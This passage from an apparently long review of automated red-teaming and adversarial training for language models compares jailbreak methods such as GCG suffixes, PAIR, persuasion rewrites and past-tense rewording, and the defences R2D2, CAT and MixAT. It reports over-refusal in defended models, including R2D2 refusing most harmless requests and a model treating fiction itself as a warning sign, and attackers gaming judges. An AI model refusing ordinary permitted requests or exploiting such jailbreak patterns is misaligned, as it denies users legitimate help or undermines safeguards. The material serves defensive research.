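|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.05 | – | – |
| Novelty bonuses from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.21 | – | – |
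| Goal graders and examples, one step | 89% | 0.31 | 32% | 0.56 |
| Several steps, rewarded for any difference | 86% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Several steps, rewarded for difference in style | 79% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.62 |

For jailbreaks, the full method's attacks were almost ten times as diverse in style as those from ordinary reinforcement learning, but their success rate was 17 percentage points lower. Among the three new methods, each gain in jailbreak diversity also came with a lower success rate, although the differences in success were small compared with the variation between training runs. In the injection tests, rewarding differences in style rather than differences of any kind raised style diversity but lowered success from 42% to 35%.

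Ordinary reinforcement learning and the multi-step method both reached 100% on jailbreaks on the best attempt for each goal, so that measure alone would not have shown the difference between them.

The diversity scores may also overstate how much the attacks vary, because an attacker can exploit a measure of diversity just as it can exploit a measure of success. Beutel and colleagues found that attackers trained with novelty bonuses produced attacks that looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though they scored well above ordinary reinforcement learning on diversity.

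### When the attacker ignores the goal

The jailbreak success rates in the table come from OpenAI's moderation API, a classifier that flags harmful text but doesn't check whether the reply meets the attacker's goal. When the researchers used the goal graders instead, success fell to 15% for the one-step method and 3% for both multi-step methods. It was zero for ordinary reinforcement learning, whose published examples repeat the same question whatever the goal.

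The reward explains much of this. For jailbreaks, the success score was the average of the goal grader's score and the moderation score, so an attack could earn half the maximum without meeting its goal. Suppose each score is either 0 or 1. An attack that triggers the moderation classifier 90% of the time but never meets its goal would earn 0.45 on average, while an attack that does both 30% of the time and neither otherwise would earn 0.30.

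Multiplying the two scores would reverse this, giving 0 and 0.30. Beutel and colleagues mention the option but report no test of it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses a product of this kind:

$$\frac{a(c+d)}{200}$$

Here $a$, $c$ and $d$ are a judge's ratings from 0 to 10 for how well the reply matches the objective, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. A reply that doesn't match the objective gets no reward, however harmful it is. The drawback is that rewards are sparser early in training.

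The attacker mostly ignored the separate goals in the jailbreak experiment, which weakens the case for them there. In a further test with one run per configuration, the goal graders alone did not increase diversity, but the reward for resembling the example did. The injection experiment is better evidence for the method because its only success reward came from the goal grader, so the attacker had to pursue the goal to earn anything. But the same kind of grader also measured final success, so any grader mistakes the attacker had learned to exploit would be counted as successes.

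### Finding the judge's mistakes

As the target model improves, more of the successes a judge reports are false, even if the attacker isn't exploiting the judge's errors. If a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, about 95% of the reported successes are real when half of all attacks work, but only about 15% are real when 1% of attacks work. Training the attacker on the judge's score makes this worse.

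Nasr and colleagues saw this happen when they tested published defences. One defence, StruQ, trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attacker had to make the model produce a chosen phrase, and the reward depended on the probability the model assigned to that phrase. When the attacker could choose both the phrase and the surrounding text, it learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetition. This scored highly but revealed little about the defence.

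Checks of an agent's actions can also fail. In the human attack contest run by Nasr and colleagues, software decided whether an agent had carried out the attacker's task. The organisers found that some of its decisions were wrong, and had people rule on appeals.

A strict yes/no check leaves fewer errors to exploit, but it makes the reward sparse. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 in their evolutionary search. It makes sense to guide the search with a graded score and count successes with a stricter check.

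### Replies that comply but don't help

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported a case similar to the useless translations that Nguyen and colleagues found. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for attacking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average. OpenAI's moderation API underrated them by 0.16, and its ranking of jailbreak methods correlated slightly negatively with the human ranking (−0.10). In one published example, the target agreed enthusiastically to a harmful request but only returned the request cut into pieces. The moderation API scored this as a complete success,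 while the StrongREJECT judge gave it zero.

StrongREJECT avoids the error because it also scores how useful the answer is. Its ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. A small model trained to imitate the judge produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.90.

Souly and colleagues also investigated why so many successful jailbreaks produce poor answers. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed. Dolphin would answer the requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on its abilities. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals elsewhere tended to reduce answer quality the most. An attack search that rewards any reply without a refusal will therefore tend to favour jailbreaks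 that make the answers useless.

Two jailbreaks that use a language model to rewrite or argue for the request still scored well. Choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request gave average scores of at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three safety-trained models tested.

False successes can also harm the defence. If the judge marks a useless or harmless reply as a successful attack, adversarial training corrects the model for giving it. Enough of these examples could make the model refuse more often without making it safer.

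### Checking the judge on the search's own output

The most direct check is to have people read the apparent successes, as Nasr and colleagues did. This takes a lot of work when a search produces thousands, so researchers often read a sample and use a second judge for the rest. The second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the judge that supplied the reward. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used a separate model, GPT-4o, for its final tests and compared automated scores with human ratings.

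The choice of replies for the check also matters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified samples to assess language-model judges in adversarial tests, and found them only slightly better than a coin flip on average. StrongREJECT found high agreement between its judge and human ratings, but its correlations concern the ranking of whole jailbreak methods, where errors on individual replies can average out. Its human ratings also covered existing jailbreaks, not attacks optimised against its judge, so the high agreement does not guarantee that the judge will stay accurate once an attacker starts maximising its score.

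A search does not always need a model as judge. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a different scorer for each kind of target. For over-refusal, the scorer only needs to detect whether the system refused.

### An attacker tested on unfamiliar goals

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) took the idea of separate goals further in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained an attacker on some goals and tested it on others, using a different measure of success. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had itself been safety-trained. A larger model wrote five yes/no questions for each training goal, and a judge used them to decide whether an attack had worked.

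Most of the 15 training goals concerned offensive content. The unfamiliar goals included producing malware and writing code that relies on nonexistent software packages. Detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, determined success on these goals. The detectors mostly search for fixed patterns in the text and were not used in training.

On familiar goals, the version that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On unfamiliar goals, the figures were 29% and 21%. Another version reached 38% on unfamiliar goals, but a developer choosing by validation results would not have picked it. Some of what the attacker learned carried over to unfamiliar goals, but much less than the first result suggests. The goals and the measure of success changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

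The attacker could also overfit. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unfamiliar ones peaked earlier. Training did not increase diversity. Adding a diversity reward helped in some runs but caused others to collapse.

Padmakumar and colleagues kept the detectors out of training because an attacker had exploited one in an earlier version. They had used the malware detector to reward that attacker, which learned to make vague requests for a script. The detector checked only whether the response contained code, so it counted harmless scripts as malware. The researchers found no significant exploitation of this kind when they used the question-based judge and many goals.

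The detectors also made mistakes in the final tests. They missed code in languages they didn't cover and counted replies as successes when the target refused the actual request but offered related code. For some goals, no attack succeeded because the process that wrote the attacker's instructions had changed the goal into something the detector wasn't designed to find. The 29% could therefore be too high or too low.

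### Repairing the target and its reward model

A faulty judge can do more damage when it is the reward model, the model of people's preferences that scores the target's answers during training. If the reward model scores a harmful reply highly, further training makes the target more likely to give such replies.

In *ARES* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues search for failures in both the target model and the reward model, and repair both. An attacking model combines a topic, a persona, a task and a tactic into a request. It also writes a harmful reply and a safe one, to test which the reward model scores higher. The target answers the request, and a separate judge rates the answer. Combinations that expose failures become more likely in later attempts, with a cap to prevent any one component from dominating.

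The researchers first repair the reward model, using the cases in which it preferred harmful replies. They then use the repaired reward model to train the target on requests that the target had answered harmfully. Both stages include ordinary helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent over-refusal.

The target was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 75% to 95%. Training on a larger general safety dataset gave 88%. Repairing only the target with 3,000 successful attacks gave 86%, while repairing both the target and the reward model with 2,000 samples gave 91%. This suggests that repairing the reward model helps, and that the gain doesn't simply come from more data. Wrong refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%, but reached 19% when the researchers left out the examples meant to prevent them.

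Liang and colleagues checked the judge on 100 replies from the search, and three security researchers agreed with all its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Liang and colleagues also point out that they train the target with the repaired reward model, not this judge, which avoids optimising the target directly against the judge. The separation is incomplete, however, because the judge selected the failures used for the repair, and the final safety tests used the same judging instructions.

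When the researchers searched again after the repair, the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They judged most of the remaining failures to be ambiguous cases, where stricter training would increase over-refusal. But the new search built its requests the same way as the search that supplied the training data. It did not cover multi-turn conversations, and the researchers did not design the repair to resist strings tuned by gradient-guided search. The drop to 4.3% is good evidence that the repair worked against this attacker, but much weaker evidence about attackers that use other methods.

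## R2D2: a model trained against one known attack

In early 2024, researchers from the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions trained a small open model to resist one attack, then tested it against more than a dozen others. They called the training method Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report that the model resisted the attack used in its training better than any other open model they tested. Attacks that rewrote the request in ordinary language still succeeded against it about half the time.

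### The worst input in an allowed set

Researchers usually write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal N(x)}\mathcal L_\theta(x',y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is the response the model should give, and $\mathcal N(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. The loss $\mathcal L_\theta$ is high when a model with weights $\theta$ is unlikely to give the right response. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker searches for the altered request with the highest loss. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the weights to lower that loss on average. The attacker then searches again against the new weights.

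If the loss on the worst allowed input is low, it is low on every allowed input. That would be a real guarantee, but only if the attacker could find the worst input, and with text this is hopeless. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 (about the size of Llama 2's) can take roughly $10^{90}$ forms. A full run of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the gradient-guided suffix search, tries about 256,000 of them. The search returns some input $\hat x$, for which

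$$\mathcal L_\theta(\hat x,y)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal N(x)}\mathcal L_\theta(x',y)$$

Training lowers the left side, but it lowers the right side only if the model generalises from inputs the search can reach to inputs it misses.

The choice of $\mathcal N(x)$ matters as much as the quality of the search. For image classifiers, researchers usually allow only changes too small to alter what a person sees. Mazeika and colleagues point out that someone attacking a language model has no such limit, because any text that produces the harmful answer will do. A developer who trains only on requests followed by a suffix has chosen a convenient set, and attackers can use text outside it.

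### A pool of half-finished attacks

GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of R2D2's size. R2D2's training used eight attacks in each of 500 updates, so generating every attack from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

Mazeika and colleagues avoided this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks throughout training. Before each update, they drew eight from the pool at random and ran five steps of the suffix search on each, using the model's current weights. They then trained the model on the results and kept the improved suffixes for later. After every 50 updates, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Each place in the pool received about 110 search steps on average, compared with 500 in a full GCG attack. The method relies on the model changing little between updates, so an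 old suffix remains a good starting point.

Each attack $x_i$ came with a target string $t_i$, the harmful reply that the search was trying to make more probable. Training minimised the sum of three losses. Two of them were

$$\mathcal L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a string. The away loss penalises the model for giving the target string a high probability, and the toward loss rewards a fixed refusal. A model could do well on both by refusing everything, so the third loss trained it to imitate good answers in ordinary conversations.

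### Results against other attacks

Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on similar conversations, but without the adversarial training. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench's 400 text-only requests.

| Attack | How it produces inputs | Zephyr | R2D2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
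| Human jailbreaks | Fixed templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary search over readable text | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| PAP | Rewriting with persuasion techniques | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, with several branches | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

Templates written by people also became much less effective against R2D2, so it had learned more than how to recognise meaningless suffixes. But Zephyr is easy to improve on, because it complied with 83% of the benchmark's 200 simplest requests even when they were undisguised. Ordinary refusal training might have produced some of the same gains.

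Llama 2 7B Chat, which had such training, is a more demanding comparison, and whether it looks safer than R2D2 depends on the attack. GCG succeeded against Llama 2 32.5% of the time, far more often than against R2D2, but PAIR and TAP each succeeded only 9.3% of the time, far less often than against R2D2.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that R2D2's robustness improved least against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training might need several kinds of attack. People who set out to break the model soon confirmed this.

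### A new search against R2D2

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) tested R2D2 on 50 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply the highest score. Their usual attack combined a hand-written prompt with a suffix tuned by random search, which changes a few tokens at a time and keeps each change that makes a compliant opening more likely. This attack succeeded on 12% of the requests.

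R2D2's training attacks all had the same layout, a request followed by a suffix, so the researchers then tried a prompt with a different layout. It succeeded on 90% of the requests without any search, and random search raised the figure to 100%.

The 90% figure is more damaging because it took only one fixed prompt, chosen after looking at how the model was trained. If a long search had been necessary, the defence could at least be said to make attacks harder. The same prompt worked less well on other models, such as Llama 2, so a standard set of attacks chosen for average performance might not have included it. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that testing with even a large set of static attacks can badly overestimate a model's robustness.

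The attacks in the same study also reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-4o and several Claude models, so R2D2 was not unusually weak. Different models needed different methods, though.

### Human testers and longer conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested four defences. They deliberately left out defences optimised against one particular attack, which excluded R2D2.

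The researchers hired experienced testers to attack the models over several turns in a chat window. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier checked the successes. For comparison, they also ran six automated attacks that each used a single message.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six | Human testers |
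|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT (latent adversarial training) | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% in its developers' tests | – | 70.4% |

Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people, so the automated results ranked the two in the wrong order.

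The comparison is not quite fair to the automated attacks, because they used default settings, while people had several turns and could choose among three randomness settings. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of longer conversations. However, a real attacker can use both, and the risk from either could not be seen in the low success rates of the automated attacks.

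### What overfitting to known attacks means

Suppose attacks from three families, A, B and C, succeed against a model in 60%, 40% and 5% of attempts. A search that rewards only success will tend to settle on family A, so the developer's archive of successful attacks contains only that family. The developer trains the model on this archive, then replays the attacks and finds that their success rate has fallen from 60% to 1%. A new search then finds family B, which still succeeds in 40% of attempts.

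This is overfitting to known attacks, because the model resists attacks like those used in training, but that resistance does not carry over to attacks found by a new search. The training did some good, since the best available attack now works 40% of the time instead of 60%, and it did no harm, since B worked just as well before. But it would be a mistake to take the 1% as an estimate of what an attacker can achieve.

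The new search has to be able to find family B, because an attacker that has collapsed to producing only family A attacks will again succeed about 1% of the time. R2D2 closely resembles the invented case, with GCG as family A and TAP as family B.

Robust overfitting, a similar term used in research on image classifiers, means overfitting to the training images rather than to the attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers on images that an attack had slightly altered, then tested them on new images altered by the same attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the error rate on the new images fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a larger collection, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

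A model with robust overfitting does worse on test examples than on training examples under the same attack, while a model overfitted to known attacks does worse when the attack changes. A model can have either problem without the other. R2D2 did well on new requests, with GCG succeeding only 6.3% of the time on the HarmBench requests reserved for testing, but it did worse when the attack changed.

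The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping, keeping the version of the model that did best on separate validation images, worked about as well as any more elaborate remedy they tried. Early stopping would not have helped R2D2 if the validation attacks had also come from GCG, because the model would have done very well against them throughout training. To detect overfitting to known attacks, a developer has to keep whole kinds of attack out of training, as well as some of the requests.

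### Searching among embeddings

If the allowed set was too narrow, the obvious remedy is to widen it, but GCG is too slow for that. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for continuous attacks instead of text ones.

A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. GCG has to swap one token for another, but the new method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), shifts the numbers directly. If $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for request $x$, the allowed set becomes

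$$\mathcal N(x)=\{E(x)+\delta:\ \|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every token } i\}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the shift applied to token $i$ and $\epsilon$ is its maximum size. Because these numbers can change by any small amount, gradients are a good guide, and ten steps are enough. Producing one attack takes less than a hundredth of the computation that R2D2 needs, and the whole training run is 299 times cheaper.

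Hardly any of the shifted embeddings correspond to real tokens, so no user could type these attacks. Even so, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the training made five small models much more resistant to text attacks, including GCG and PAIR. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains this by deriving, for a simplified kind of transformer, a limit on the error that text attacks can cause. The limit falls as training allows larger shifts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on text suffixes of one length also protected models against quadratically longer ones. Both results concern variations on attacks that add or alter something but leave the request's wording unchanged.

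### Adding rewritten requests

A small shift in embeddings does not turn a blunt request into a persuasive letter. *MixAT* (2025) therefore combines both kinds of change. During training, a language model rewrites some of the harmful requests using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the method then searches for the worst small shift around each rewritten request:

$$\mathcal N(x)=\{E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\}$$

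where $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions of $x$. In the default version, half the training attacks start from a rewritten request and half from the original.

The researchers compared several kinds of training on Zephyr 7B by testing the resulting models on 40 HarmBench requests. In the table, "any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven tests, including the plain request, succeeded. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests from XSTest that the model answered.

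| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | TAP | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten requests only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
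| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but let through 65% of the persuasive rewrites. The model trained only on rewritten requests had the opposite weakness, stopping nearly all the rewrites but letting through 55% of the GCG attacks. An attacker who could try every attack would have broken both models on 77.5% of the requests.

MixAT brought that down to 15%. Its training did not include PAIR or TAP, so some of the resistance carried over to new attacks. But both closely resemble the training attacks, which also use a language model to rewrite the request. GCG, the attack least similar to those used in training, remained the most successful. Making GCG attacks a tenth of the training mix cut GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5% but raised the estimated cost of a training run from about $11 to $80.

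Running the search during training also mattered. When the researchers instead generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. Nasr and colleagues reported the same for image classifiers.

These figures are rough. With 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 percentage points, and results can vary considerably between runs of the same attack. In three runs against the same CAT model, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. The attacks were also standard ones, and standard attacks made R2D2 look much safer than a prompt chosen with its training in mind did. MixAT's 15% is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

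### The cost in refused requests

R2D2 answered only a third of the harmless XSTest requests. These are written to sound risky, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process, so they exaggerate how often a model would refuse in ordinary use. But Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 plainly harmless requests, such as asking for a story, in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones. *MixAT* reports that R2D2 answered only 30% of these, compared with 97.5% for CAT.

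Researchers had missed this earlier because they tested safety with a chat template but tested usefulness largely without one. Chat models expect this template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends, and a real service would use it for every message. With the template on, R2D2 often refused innocent questions. Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the safety objective and to the grammar of the harmful requests.

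Another result in *MixAT* supports this. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of the 40 HarmBench requests, but on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests taken from XSTest. Against CAT, PAIR did no better on the XSTest requests than on the HarmBench ones. R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse sentences that looked like its training requests, whether or not they were harmful. If so, it overfitted to the style of the requests as well as to the attack, and a test set written in the same style could not reveal the overfitting to style.

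MixAT is less extreme but has the same problem, and it is worse on the more capable models.

| Model | Any attack, before | Any attack, after MixAT | XSTest answered, before | XSTest answered, after MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 47.2% |

The models still answered 85% to 90% of the plainly harmless requests. A developer might accept that rate for a model with dangerous capabilities, but few users would accept it in a general assistant.

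However, equally safe models can differ in how often they over-refuse. The researchers trained Zephyr three times with MixAT, changing only the random seed. All three models were equally resistant, with at least one attack succeeding on 12.5% of the requests, but they answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the XSTest requests. A developer could train several versions and keep the one that refuses least.

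### Wider training sets in 2026

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) divide the problem into two kinds of error. The search may miss the worst input near a training request, or the training requests may not represent the ways people would naturally ask for the same thing. They argue that methods like CAT handle the search error well but neglect the gaps in the data, which leaves models vulnerable to simple rewordings.

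To fill those gaps, the researchers started from a harmful answer and worked backwards to requests that might have produced it. Most language models write from left to right, so they can't easily do this. A diffusion language model can, because it fills in missing text anywhere in a passage. The researchers gave one the beginning of a harmful answer and had it write 1,000 possible requests. They kept the 16 most effective for each of 100 harmful behaviours, then applied CAT to the resulting 1,600. These requests were more varied than GCG attacks and worked on more models. Hu and colleagues report that the method made models substantially more robust than earlier adversarial training did.

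They also prove that their training objective is close to the true average risk if the diffusion model is close to the real distribution of requests. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and the two distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation distance), the two risks differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. This is reassuring about typical requests but much less so about attackers, because even with a small $\varepsilon$ the diffusion model can miss some rare requests altogether, and an attacker can search for those.

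Another way to widen the training set is to let a trained attacker find the attacks. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist what it found. To check whether the source of the attacks mattered, they repeated the procedure with attacks from PAIR, keeping everything else the same. They scored replies with StrongREJECT, which measures how much a reply helps with a harmful request.

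Training on the learned attacks cut the average score across five kinds of attack by 43.2%, while training on PAIR attacks cut it by 28.6%. The model trained on PAIR attacks improved sharply against PAIR, which helped its average because PAIR was one of the five, but it improved much less against the others. This is a clear demonstration of overfitting to known attacks, although it involves only one small model. The model trained on the learned attacks was still far from secure, since the score of PAIR, which adapts to each refusal, fell by only 20% to 28%.

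The defended model's over-refusal also varied with the type of request. It wrongly refused none of 100 ordinary requests but answered only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, including 96% of those about the privacy of public figures and 8% of those set in games or fiction. The attacker had relied heavily on fictional settings, so the model had apparently learned to treat fiction itself as a warning sign. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a sensible trade-off, since so many jailbreaks use role-play. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

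A defence trained on narrow data can still block other kinds of attack. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that selects a few of a model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and changes the strength of their output. The method rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on undisguised harmful requests, GCG attacks and human-written jailbreaks together, 97.2% when trained on GCG attacks alone, and 96.4% when trained on undisguised requests alone. Over-refusal stayed between 10% and 11.5% throughout.

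This may be because, when a method adjusts only a few components, the model has little capacity to memorise the wording of particular attacks, so training has to strengthen whatever the model already uses to recognise harm. If so, how a defence changes the model may matter as much as the variety of attacks it trains on. But these are average rejection rates across known kinds of attack, and R2D2 also looked strong against most of those until someone designed a prompt based on how it was trained.

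## Refusals that fail when a request is reworded

Two studies from 2024 found that models which refused a harmful request would often answer if asked for much the same thing in other words. The studies ran no search, and they did not need the close knowledge of a model's training that researchers had when they broke R2D2 with a single prompt.

### Questions written from the answers

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues started from the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. A model without safety training wrote 100 long answers to each request, and a filter kept the harmful ones. GPT-4o then read each remaining answer and wrote ten questions that the answer would fit. The researchers continued until they had 1,000 different questions per request. They neither used a target model's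 replies to improve the questions nor asked GPT-4o to get around refusals. For comparison, GPT-4o paraphrased each request 1,000 times.

The table shows the share of the 100 requests for which at least one or at least ten of the 1,000 versions produced a harmful answer. The second column shows the result of repeating each original request 100 times.

| Target | Original request, 100 tries | Related questions, at least 1 | Related questions, at least 10 | Paraphrases, at least 1 | Paraphrases, at least 10 |
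|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 89% | 68% | 67% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 91% | 50% | 53% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3% | 89% | 68% | 68% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% | 99% | 89% | 92% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 50% | 96% | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 97% | 79% | 91% | 90% |

The "at least 1" figures make the models look more vulnerable than they are. On average, only 36 of the 1,000 related questions worked against GPT-4o, and 19 against Gemma. With so many tries, even a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would produce at least one false success for 63% of requests. Such errors affect the "at least 10" columns much less. The judge also assessed each reply against the new question, so some successes may be harmful answers to a slightly different request.

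The three newer models, in the top half of the table, almost never answered the original requests, and Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the models' developers had trained on those requests. These models answered related questions more often than paraphrases. The other three answered paraphrases more often, with Mistral 7B answering an average of 357 paraphrases per request but only 95 related questions. We would expect this pattern if the newer models had learned to refuse those particular requests and close variants of them, but not slightly less similar questions. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the training data.

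The method is of limited use to an attacker because it needs a model that has already given the harmful answer. It also gives the target some help, since details from that answer end up in the question. But it is a good test of defences that rely on attacks looking strange or breaking easily. One such defence, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to the input and checks whether the attack still works. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut the success rate of a prompt tuned by random search from 93% to 4%, but reduced that of the related questions only from 95% to 82%.

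### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a simpler attack. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each of the same 100 requests as a question about how people did this in the past. They tried 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged any of the replies harmful. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

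| Target | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of this, since a single past-tense rewrite worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured success rate also depends on which model judges the responses. With Llama 3 70B as judge, past-tense rewrites succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o and 25% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

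OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted a well-known attack better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it was more vulnerable to past-tense rewrites. When scored by the same judge, suffixes tuned on another model by gradient-guided search worked on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against GPT-4o. Past-tense rewrites worked on 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o.

### Training on the rewording

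The obvious fix is to add past-tense requests to the refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept these refusal examples fixed and varied how many ordinary conversations they mixed in. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

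| Refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred training examples were enough to stop past-tense requests from getting through. But of the models that let none through, even the one that refused the fewest harmless requests still refused more than a fifth of them. These were borderline cases, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. The 2% mix is arguably the best of the four. It let through slightly fewer past-tense requests and refused slightly fewer harmless ones than Llama 3 8B, which let through 27% and refused 19%.

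The test requests were new, but they were in the same tense as the training examples. The researchers did not test the repaired models on the future tense or any other rewording. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can fix a known weakness, but it provides no evidence that the fix helps with other weaknesses.

### Later models

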